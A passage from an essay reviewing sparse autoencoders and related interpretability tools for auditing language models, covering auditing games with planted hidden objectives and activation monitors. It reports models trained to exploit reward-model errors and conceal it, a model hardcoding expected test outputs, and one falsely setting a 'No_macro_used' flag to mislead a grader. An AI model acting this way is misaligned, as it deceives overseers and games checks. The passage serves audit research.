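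loss = Σₜ [‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)]

Making the loss small is the same as making exp(−loss) large. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, this splits into two factors:

exp(−loss) = exp(−Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²) × exp(−Σₜ λR(zₜ))

Bayes' rule has the same form. The probability of the strengths given the activations is proportional to the probability of the activations given the strengths, times the prior probability of the strengths. The first factor above measures how well the strengths explain the activations. The second doesn't mention the activations at all, so it plays the part of the prior:

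P(z₁, z₂, …) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × …

A joint probability that is a product of one factor per token describes independent events, like separate rolls of a die. Every factor has the same form, so the prior also implies that each token needs about the same number of latents, wherever it is in the text. TopK SAEs have no penalty, but they limit the number of active latents for each token separately, so the same conclusion applies.

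If researchers compute the activations for a million texts and then shuffle them across all the tokens, the total loss stays the same. The penalty also doesn't favour latents that stay active from token to token. Suppose each of ten tokens in a passage about Harry Potter needs a latent with strength 1. The total penalty is 10 whether one latent is active on all ten tokens or ten different latents are active on one token each.

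Even with this prior, an SAE can learn a latent that stays active throughout a passage if the activations themselves carry the topic from token to token. Many SAEs have such latents, although the training objective adds no reward for learning them.

### Activations that grow along the text

The assumption fits real activations badly. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B occupy at each position in a text. The number rose steadily through the text, but it stayed almost constant in artificial data that they constructed to have the same statistics at every position.

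They also measured how much of a token's activation could be rebuilt as a combination of the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, these combinations captured up to 80 per cent of the variance. Some of this would happen by chance, because Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, and 500 random directions in a space of that size would capture about 22 per cent of an unrelated vector's squared length. The rest must come from real overlap between a token and its context.

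The growth matters because an SAE can use only a limited number of latents, K, at a time. Suppose the activations near some point fill a surface with *m* dimensions, where *m* is larger than K. Any fixed set of K latents can reconstruct only a K-dimensional slice of that surface. To reconstruct all the points well, the SAE must use different sets for different points, even when the points are close together.

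The simplest case is a set of points on a sheet of paper. If one latent is active at a time, each can reconstruct only the points along a single line, so an SAE needs many latents to cover the sheet, each for a narrow strip. As a pen moves smoothly across the paper, the active latent switches from one to the next, and someone who saw only the latents would report a series of sudden changes. A small, regular effect of context in a language model could look just as abrupt.

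This could account for some of the latents that the nouns lost. Bolik and colleagues saw broadly similar trends in Gemma SAEs with about 10 to 20 active latents per token and in others with 60 to 150, which suggests that a tight limit on active latents isn't the main cause. But even 150 may be too few if the activations vary in more than 150 directions.

### Splitting an activation into old and new

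Lubana and colleagues propose a different decomposition, which they call temporal feature analysis. It divides each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

xₜ = predictable partₜ + new partₜ

An attention step computes the predictable part of each activation as a blend of earlier tokens, and an ordinary SAE then describes the remaining, new part. Only the new part has to be sparse and is treated as independent from one token to the next. On ordinary text, stories and computer code, the method rebuilt Gemma 2 2B's activations about as well as standard SAEs. The predictable part made up roughly three quarters or more of the length of the rebuilt activation, while the new part accounted for most of the variation between tokens.

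One test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong grammatical structure. In "The old man the boat", most people first read "the old man" as a phrase and then discover that "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues had a language model write 50 such sentences, along with 50 unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". They compared the codes for the subject, verb and object in each sentence.

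The similarities between predictable codes were nearly the same in both versions, and grouping words by these codes recovered the correct structure. With standard SAEs, the similarities changed a great deal, and the groups matched the misleading structure.

This is weaker evidence of correct parsing than it seems. At the word "man", a model that processes text from left to right hasn't yet processed "the boat", so it can't determine which structure is right. Lubana and colleagues argue that it should keep both possibilities open, and their results are consistent with that. But the predictable part is a blend of earlier tokens, which tends to make neighbouring words look alike in any sentence. Steady similarities could mean that the code represents the ambiguity, or that it is not very sensitive to the words.

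The result was clearer in 50 synthetic stories with distinct events, where two tokens had much more similar predictable codes if they came from the same event. The latents of standard SAEs mostly grouped tokens by word, so one "and" resembled another "and" from a different part of the plot.

Lubana and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which unrelated words lie on a hidden grid, and the predictable codes reproduced the grid more clearly than standard SAEs did. Editing the codes provided some causal evidence. For four of nine words, replacing the predictable code with another word's changed the model's next-word predictions to match that other word's position on the grid. None of the standard SAEs allowed such an edit.

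An auditor would gain a record of the slow-moving context but lose the short list of labels, because the predictable codes use about 2,000 dictionary entries. These codes vary along only 20 to 30 main directions, so a simpler description may exist, but the labelled examples so far come from the new part. The split also worked poorly in a late layer of Llama, where the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction.

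### Three ways to hold latents steady

Other researchers have kept the ordinary dictionary and changed what its latents must describe. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve a fifth of the latents for high-level information and train them to have similar activity on adjacent tokens. Write hₜ for the strengths of these latents on token *t*, and sim for the cosine similarity between two lists of strengths. The extra term in the loss is essentially

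−log [exp(sim(hₜ, hₜ₋₁)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hₜ, h⁽ʲ⁾))]

where the sum runs over the previous token and tokens from other texts. The term is small when a token resembles its neighbour more than it resembles the other texts. Without that comparison, the latents could satisfy the requirement by never changing at all.

Bhalla and colleagues tested these SAEs on exam questions. Classifiers that used them were much better than those using other SAEs at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from. They were about as good as the others at identifying parts of speech, because the other four fifths of the latents could still respond to individual words. In a text that joined a passage of Newton, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita, the high-level latents changed at the joins, while those of a Matryoshka SAE switched on and off from token to token.

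Researchers do not always want smoothness. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for abstract concepts are often active at scattered positions. Der, Kamath and Thompson therefore average the activations over a whole turn (one message from the user or the model) and train an SAE to reconstruct the average. Properties of single words mostly cancel out, while topic and style remain.

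In one of Der and colleagues' examples, a model answers that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The leading latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had active latents for wrong answers to number puzzles. These examples were chosen by hand, but a larger comparison gave a similar result. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded with 74 per cent of the turn-averaged descriptions and 95 per cent of the ordinary SAE's, which often included specific words.

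The turn-averaged SAE also reconstructs single tokens poorly. On a scale where an output of all zeros would score 1, its error was 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on single tokens. A nested version, in which half the latents reconstruct the average and all of them together reconstruct each token, had errors of 0.116 and 0.167. An ordinary SAE scored 0.162 on tokens, so combining the two levels added little error. But the average can still hide changes within a long reply, since a direction that measures 1 in the first half and −1 in the second averages to zero.

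*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what unit should replace the token and what the SAE should predict from it. The study divided ordinary documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation of the chunk it is given. The Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average activation of the neighbouring chunk, which the language model processes separately. The exact words of one chunk are little help in predicting another, so this objective favours whatever the two chunks share.

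A language model judged that 34.8 per cent of the Mean-Chunk latents represented a stable, high-level concept, compared with 17.2 per cent of an ordinary SAE's. The difference was larger in a test on backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan for another. Wang and colleagues removed giveaway words such as "wait" from the passages but kept the change of plan. The best Mean-Chunk latent detected 66 per cent of these passages, while the ordinary and Temporal SAEs each detected under 5 per cent. On the original reasoning passages, which included the giveaway words, the Temporal SAE did best.

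Cross-Chunk was strongest at matching two passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the Temporal SAE.

| SAE | What training holds steady | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | High-level latents across adjacent tokens | Tracks topics while keeping detail about tokens | May miss concepts that appear at scattered positions |
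| Turn-averaged | One set of latents for a whole message | Describes the character of a reply | Loses the order and position of words |
| Mean-Chunk | One set of latents for a passage | Detects reasoning without giveaway words | Loses the order and position of words |
| Cross-Chunk | What neighbouring passages share | Matches passages that use different words | Drops what is particular to one passage |

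In each case the researchers designed the method to produce this steadiness. What a latent indicates could still change over a conversation, even if the latent stays active throughout. These methods reduce one source of confusion, the flicker from token to token, but they don't include a rule for how context changes what a latent indicates. The backtracking test comes closest to checking what a latent indicates, since it changes the wording and keeps the meaning.

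### Binding a word to its role

Averages and sums also don't record who does what. "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" involve the same concepts, so a plain list of concepts is the same for both. A dictionary could have separate entries for the actor as subject and the actor as object, but every word would then need an entry for every role.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) suggest that models combine content with its role by a rule. The content, called a filler, and the role each have a vector. The rule binds them by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, then adds together the bindings for a sentence.

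Two-number vectors are enough to show how this works. Let the fillers be actor = (1, 0) and chef = (0, 1), and let the roles be subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). Writing ⊗ for binding and putting the four products in a row gives:

actor ⊗ subject = (1, 1, 0, 0)

chef ⊗ object = (0, 0, 1, −1)

Their sum, (1, 1, 1, −1), represents "The actor will see the chef" without the verb. Exchanging the roles gives (1, −1, 1, 1), so the two sentences now have different sums.

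The rule also works in reverse. Averaging the first two numbers and averaging the last two recovers the subject, which is (1, 0), the actor, for the first sentence and (0, 1), the chef, for the second. Taking half the difference within each pair recovers the object, which is (0, 1) for the first sentence and (1, 0) for the second.

In this example, the vectors for "actor as subject", (1, 1, 0, 0), and "actor as object", (1, −1, 0, 0), are perpendicular. An SAE could learn a stable latent for each, but nothing in the dictionary would show that both involve the same actor. The first latent would stop activating when the actor became the object. The lost "shovel" latents might have a similar cause, if models give nouns with adjectives a different role from bare nouns.

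Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. A dictionary with a separate entry for each word in each position would need 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 entries, while the binding rule needs 82 fillers and three roles. They fitted these filler and role vectors, along with a linear map from the bindings to each model's activations. The fit explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in three embedding models and more than 60 per cent in three language models, which could leave nearly 40 per cent unexplained in the language models.

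They could also construct an SAE without training it on the activations, by computing a latent for each pair of filler and role. For all six models, these latents were almost always more active on sentences containing their pair than on other sentences, with scores between 94.9 and 99.98 per cent.

Zhang and McCoy ran a causal test on prompts in which the model has to remember who saw whom. Researchers often study such prompts by inserting an activation from one sentence into another. Zhang and McCoy instead used only the fitted vectors to calculate the change that a different subject should make. Across layers and positions, the effects on the model's output were almost identical to those of the ordinary method, with correlations of at least 0.9998. In a smaller experiment, they left some pairs of filler and role out of the fitting, and the rule still described sentences that contained those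 pairs.

Success on pairs left out of the fitting distinguishes a rule from a long list. But the sentences all had the same simple structure, and Zhang and McCoy supplied the roles themselves. Ordinary text has relative clauses, missing subjects and many roles that nobody has named.

### How close this comes to a generative lexicon

A generative lexicon also has to predict how a word's contribution changes. In "Kate began the novel", coercion turns the novel from an object into an event, such as reading it. Binding a filler to a role does not change the filler, so the actor is represented the same way whether the actor sees somebody or somebody sees the actor. "The novel" is the grammatical object in both "began the novel" and "bought the novel", so a rule that uses only grammatical roles would treat it the same way in both, although only "began" calls for an event.

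Temporal feature analysis has the opposite limitation. Its attention step can respond to almost anything in the preceding text, so it could in principle capture a shift like this one. But it predicts part of an activation rather than which reading a latent will have, so a researcher could use it to subtract the effect of context without being able to describe that effect.

Binding could be extended to a word's own entry. The purpose and origin of a novel would become roles, with reading and writing as their fillers:

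novel = reading ⊗ purpose + writing ⊗ origin + …

"Began" would then recover the filler of one of these roles, just as the averages above recovered the subject. To test this, researchers could fit the vector for "purpose" on some nouns and use it to predict what a model represents when "began" comes before others. Success on new nouns would be good evidence for a generative rule. Prediction would be harder when the setting overrides the default, as when Kate works in a bindery and begins mending the book. A rule that used only the verb and the noun would get such cases wrong, and a rule that used the whole setting might be no simpler than the model itself.

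## What audits need from a concept dictionary

An auditor may not need a rule for how context changes a latent's meaning, depending on what the latent is used for. In discovery, an active latent suggests a hypothesis, which the auditor then tests with other evidence. A shift in meaning does more harm in assurance, where the auditor takes an inactive latent as a sign that something is absent and nobody checks further.

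### Leads and all-clears

Suppose an auditor thinks that one reply in ten is deceptive and looks at a "deception" latent on each reply. Let p be the share of replies that are deceptive. Let r be the share of deceptive replies on which the latent is active, and f the share of honest replies on which it is active. By Bayes' rule:

P(deceptive, if active) = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

P(deceptive, if inactive) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

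The first row below gives the values of r and f that the auditor measured on sample texts. The other rows give values they might have in the conversations that matter for the audit.

| Reading | r | f | Chance of deception if active | Chance of deception if inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Weaker | 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
| Reversed | 5% | 90% | 0.6% | 51% |

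With the weaker reading, an active latent still raises the chance of deception from 10 to 40 per cent, so the lead is worth following. With the reversed reading, nearly every lead is false, but the auditor will notice this after checking a few. The auditor has no such safeguard for the all-clears, and believes that a reply with an inactive latent has a 1.2 per cent chance of being deceptive when the true figure could be 7.6 per cent with the weaker reading or 51 per cent with the reversed one. The chakras conversation showed that reversals happen, at least with directions fitted by regression.

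Looking at more replies helps discovery a great deal. If the latent is active on only 30 per cent of deceptive replies, and the replies are independent, the chance that it is active on at least one of ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. Ten inactive readings give weaker assurance than this figure suggests, because the replies may not be independent. If the model is playing a role that changes the reading, the latent may be inactive on all ten replies even though they are deceptive.

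In their position paper, Peng and colleagues use a similar distinction to argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows beforehand which concept to look for. One of their examples is a study of what makes people click on headlines. The study's researchers trained an SAE on the headlines' embeddings, picked out the latents that predicted clicks and labelled them.

Once a latent has suggested a concept such as protest, a person or a language model can mark every headline for that concept, so testing whether protests attract clicks no longer depends on the SAE. The test would still work if the latent had missed half the headlines about protests. If the latent were used for detection, each of those misses would be an error in the final result.

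This is a good argument for using SAEs to generate hypotheses, but follow-up tests only filter out bad hypotheses and can't correct for concepts the SAE missed. An auditor who searches for unknown problems and finds none is likely to report that the model looks safe, and so use a discovery method to provide assurance.

### An objective the dictionary had no entry for

Auditing games show how well a search works when there is a flaw to find. Researchers plant one in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which three of four human teams detected the model's hidden objective.

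*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the game, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model's odd habits all exploit known errors in reward models.

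In a later experiment, AI agents replaced the human teams. They could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got similar results with an SAE trained only on generic text. It gave their agents latents for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help them succeed.

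The chocolate latent was a correct lead, though an auditor could have found the habit by asking for a few recipes. The missing latent is more worrying because an auditor who searched this dictionary for signs of a hidden objective would have found nothing, even if every latent meant the same thing in every context. Stable meanings are necessary for assurance but not enough. The dictionary must also have an entry for the problem, and an auditor looking for unknown problems can't check that it does.

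### SAEs compared with simpler tools

Testing a tool on one planted objective can't show how useful it is in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Each behaviour appears in four versions, which combine two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

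The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with chat alone. The best tools needed no access to activations. In one, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text instead of replying in a chat. This raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. SAEs helped little on any of the four kinds of model.

The SAE did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. None described a bias, but they led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed its scepticism. Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs for this kind of discovery. However, the best of the other tools succeeded in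 14 or 15 of the 16 runs.

A relevant latent doesn't help if the auditor can't work out what to test. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE had an active latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. In response, the agents asked the model general questions about puzzles and code, but never gave it the kind of problem that would have revealed the cheating.

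Poor leads also do more harm than the invented example implies. One tool steered the model towards honesty, and the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Agents with this tool used their limited budget on false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. A shifted reading could waste an agent's time in the same way, so it does little harm to discovery only if checking a lead takes little effort.

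The choice of texts also matters, because latents that are inactive on generic prompts provide no assurance about a behaviour that appears only with particular users. The SAE tool showed the agent which latents were active on 50 generic prompts. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. No tool that used activations helped the agent find it. The agent did find it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when a helper model prompted the audited model to write *users'* messages, because the audited model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

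These results probably understate what SAEs could do for a better investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools to narrow as agents improve. The SAE had also been published by the company Goodfire for the ordinary Llama model, so it had no entries made for the planted behaviours. But anyone who reuses a concept dictionary on a new model faces the same limitation.

### Labelling a dictionary once

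In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) argue that an auditor shouldn't have to train and label a new dictionary for each model. They claim that what activates a feature and what it means "does not change when a new target arrives, and can be curated once". They build a shared dictionary, called an atlas, from a panel of reference models.

The atlas has 65,536 entries. Its encoder takes the activations h₁ to h₄ that four reference models compute for the same text, and produces one list of strengths:

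z = E(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄)

Each reference model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from z. To audit a fifth model, researchers freeze the encoder and the labels and fit only a new decoder D. The fifth model's activation h then has two parts:

h = Dz + residual

The first part describes the model using labelled entries. Wu and Che train a separate, smaller SAE on the residual to find what the panel doesn't cover.

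The experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two atlases trained on web text. One atlas was trained without Mistral and the other without Qwen, so each of those two models could serve as a newcomer. The table gives the share of variance that the atlas failed to reconstruct.

| Model | As a member of the panel | As a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen | 53% | 73% |

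So the labelled entries account for less than half of what varies in a new model's activations. The residual SAE has to cover the rest, and its latents need new labels for every model. (For a modified Mistral, Wu and Che report a decoder that misses only 11.7 per cent on neutral text, which is hard to square with the 59 per cent.)

The claim that labels carry over from one model to another doesn't cover changes of context within a model. A label based on web text could be right for all five models on web text but wrong for all five late in a conversation. An atlas trained on text without chats also can't contain features that appear only in chat.

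When the atlas is applied to a new model, the strengths in z still come from the reference models, so an active "deception" entry shows how those models represent the text. The decoder D can only translate this into the new model's activations, using one fixed direction per entry. If the new model alone represents a passage differently, perhaps because of a role it has adopted, z stays the same and the difference goes into the residual. Wu and Che count an active entry as evidence about the new model only if the decoder gives it substantial weight, it fits a difference in behaviour, or an intervention confirms it.

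Some effects did carry over to models left out of the atlas. Strengthening ten atlas entries linked to refusal raised the share of harmful requests refused from 28 to 58 per cent in Mistral and from 74 to 98 per cent in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. This is good evidence that a few directions keep an effect across models, at least for one well-studied behaviour.

Training also limits the idea of labelling once. The two atlases have separate lists of entries, and Wu and Che don't compare them. They trained each atlas from three random seeds and report how well the copies rebuild activations, but not whether the copies contain the same entries. SAEs trained from different seeds often contain different ones. Labels can therefore be reused as long as the atlas stays frozen, but may no longer apply if the panel changes.

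### Finding the planted mousse

To test the residual, Wu and Che used small add-ons to the weights to give Mistral and Qwen three hidden objectives: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the worship of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They trained a residual SAE for each case and ranked its latents by how much more active they were when the model pursued the objective. In all six runs, three seeds for each model, a latent for the planted objective ranked first. On Mistral, the best relevant latent ranked twelfth on average in an ordinary SAE and ninth in a dictionary trained jointly on Mistral and Llama.

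The perfect score is less impressive because the residual SAEs learned from transcripts that already showed the objective. For the mousse, the training data was 17,056 tokens, more than half of them from replies to prompts that bring out the promotion. Anyone who read those transcripts would have noticed the mousse. The test shows that the residual can help locate a known behaviour inside a model, but not that the method finds behaviours nobody has seen.

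The comparison with other dictionaries has the same weakness. The ordinary SAE learned from 400 million tokens, far more than the transcripts could supply, so mousse must have been a tiny part of its training. The SAE's lower ranking could be due entirely to its training text, not to the atlas. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts would separate the two explanations.

The intervention results are stronger, but they also depend on where the intervention is applied. When Wu and Che subtracted the top latents' directions at every step of a reply, the planted behaviour fell from 100 per cent of replies to none, though the replies could become generic. When they subtracted the directions only while the model was reading the prompt, the behaviour stayed at 100 per cent, even at four times the strength.

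The main problem for assurance is that the residual depends on the panel of reference models as well as on the model being audited. A flaw that all the reference models share will have ordinary entries in the atlas and won't stand out in the residual. Conversely, a pattern may stand out because the reference models lack it. In Qwen, Wu and Che found residual latents connected with framing political questions in terms of law and order. Suppressing these latents reduced that framing from 100 to 42 per cent of replies on the tested topics. Wu and Che note that the panel contained only Western-trained models, and that a different panel might have absorbed the pattern into the atlas.

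### Replacing the list with free text

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do away with the fixed list. A first language model, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training minimises the average of

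‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V(h) is the verbaliser's text and R(V(h)) is the rebuilt activation. An SAE has the same goal, but here the description in the middle is made of words instead of latents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model summarise many texts, and trained the verbaliser to produce such summaries from activations. Without this initial training, the verbaliser produced nonsense. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the reconstructor's error was small. The finished systems captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

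Free text suits a model whose meanings shift because the verbaliser writes a new description for each activation, so no entry has to keep the same meaning in every context. Where a dictionary has the label "deception", a description could distinguish a character's lie in a novel from a false statement by the model. An auditor still has to interpret the description, but it gives more information than the label.

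The two models could develop a private code, in which ordinary-looking sentences carry hidden information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The verbaliser's description can contain false claims even when the reconstruction is good. Given a couplet about a carrot, the verbaliser mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Such inventions were common, and further training didn't reduce them. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred on several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared on only one. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more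 than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which researchers can look up. To test whether a model "suspects" something, they need indirect methods, such as editing a description and observing the result. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt the activation and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than random steering did. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

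### What the descriptions found and missed

The method has worked best for discovery. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. Researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the training data. The descriptions only had to suggest a hypothesis, because the researchers could check it against the data.

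In another case, the confirmation came from SAE latents. Auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced which latents influenced the reply. They found that a latent for numbers ending in 91, active since the original problem, influenced the reply more than one for numbers ending in 92. The auditors had a narrow question about one text, so the latents were useful whether or not their interpretations held elsewhere.

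Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the reward-model game, agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new method and less than 3 per cent without it. The verbaliser was not itself trained on the invented Oxford documents, but it began as a copy of the flawed model, which had been. This probably explains why it could name a concept that the SAE lacked.

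An improvement from under 3 per cent to 15 per cent is valuable for discovery but would provide very weak assurance, since at least 85 per cent of the audits failed to identify an objective that was known to be present. The result also depended on the choice of layer. Verbalisers trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced text about reward models, while those trained two-thirds of the way through produced text only about individual habits.

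Tests of whether a model recognises that it is being tested show the same imbalance. Such recognition matters to auditors because a model might behave well only when it represents the situation as a test. According to Anthropic, the descriptions contained signs of this recognition on 26 per cent of problems from a standard coding benchmark, and on less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs, as would be expected if the signs are genuine.

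But in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from replies several thousand tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens next to an open mention of testing left it out. An auditor who relied on the descriptions would have missed mentions of testing that the model had written out.

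Reading every token would reduce this risk, but each description is hundreds of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Running an SAE or a probe on every token takes far less compute, so fixed lists keep an advantage in the kind of monitoring where shifted readings are most dangerous.

### What laboratories now do

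Anthropic's published audits mostly use these tools for discovery. The Russian replies and the rigged calculator both came up in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports Anthropic's safety tests, includes a case where the model used macros after being told not to, then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions characterized this as a way to mislead a grader. Auditors already had the suspicious code and used the activations to investigate why the model had written it.

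Overall judgements of risk can depend on evidence that doesn't come from a concept dictionary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in earlier assessments. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents could be seen in the models' behaviour without a dictionary.

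Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from complete explanations. It deprioritised SAE research after the poor results on detecting known concepts, as Peng and colleagues recount. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises evaluations as an influential example.

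Newer tools that don't use SAEs still face the problem of context. Anthropic's October 2026 update describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. A Jacobian records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another, and the original lens averages Jacobians over many tokens. Some tokens added enough noise to spoil the average. The improved lens groups similar activations, fits each group separately and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It then combines the rest into a single map for each layer, so it still applies the same map in every context.

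Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim to explain fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so auditors can learn less from its text and need its activations more.

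Monitoring is part of the new work and combines both uses. Someone can investigate an alarm, but a conversation that triggers none is treated as safe. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

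## What could serve as a stable, checkable unit of meaning

A monitor that reads activations on every token is only as good as the units it reads. Before an auditor relies on such a unit, whether it is a latent or something else, it should meet four requirements:

- Another team can find the unit again.
- People can use its label to predict when it will be active in new contexts.
- Altering it has the stated effect in those contexts.
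- When any of this fails, somebody can notice.

A unit can meet one requirement and fail the others. For example, a latent might appear in every training run but have the wrong label, or have an accurate label but no influence on the output. Even latents that function well may not be reproducible, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### When a latent is silent on text that fits its label

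The simplest candidate is a labeled latent. It takes little compute to run on every token, people can search for it by name, and some latents work on inputs very different from the texts they were trained on. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet on text alone, and its latents also responded to images. They called this a very preliminary cause for optimism, since a safety case needs labels that hold on unfamiliar inputs.

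The main weakness comes from people writing labels by looking at texts that activate the latent, so they don't see the texts that should activate it but don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 short passages that activate it and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The language model never saw a label, so a badly worded label couldn't lower the score.

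In an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The quality of the new passages didn't explain these low sensitivities. Human judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it, and called 79 per cent of them indistinguishable, compared with 83 per cent for passages that had activated the latent. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivities, at 0.85 to 0.87 for a million latents and 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000.

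The rate of 82 out of 1,347, or 6 per cent, is probably too low for long chats, because the study left out latents that were rarely active and latents that often became inactive when the passage was cut to about 20 tokens. These filters removed 79 per cent of the sample in the million-latent SAEs. The remaining latents are the ones least likely to depend on something said much earlier in a conversation.

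In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Raising K, the number of latents allowed to be active per token, from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the average rate at which the less common latents stayed active fell from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent. The most common latents were much more stable. Some of the losses are legitimate, because a latent for a particular word should be inactive when the paraphrase drops that word.

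Latents close to the cutoff between the K strongest and the rest were the most likely to drop out. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1 per cent dropped out, compared with 0.6 per cent in the group farthest from it. An auditor can compute this distance from a single text without writing any paraphrases, so it is a quick way to flag latents that may drop out. But it isn't clear how to choose K. Tian and colleagues found that allowing more active latents raised average sensitivity, but they tested other SAEs and included much rarer latents.

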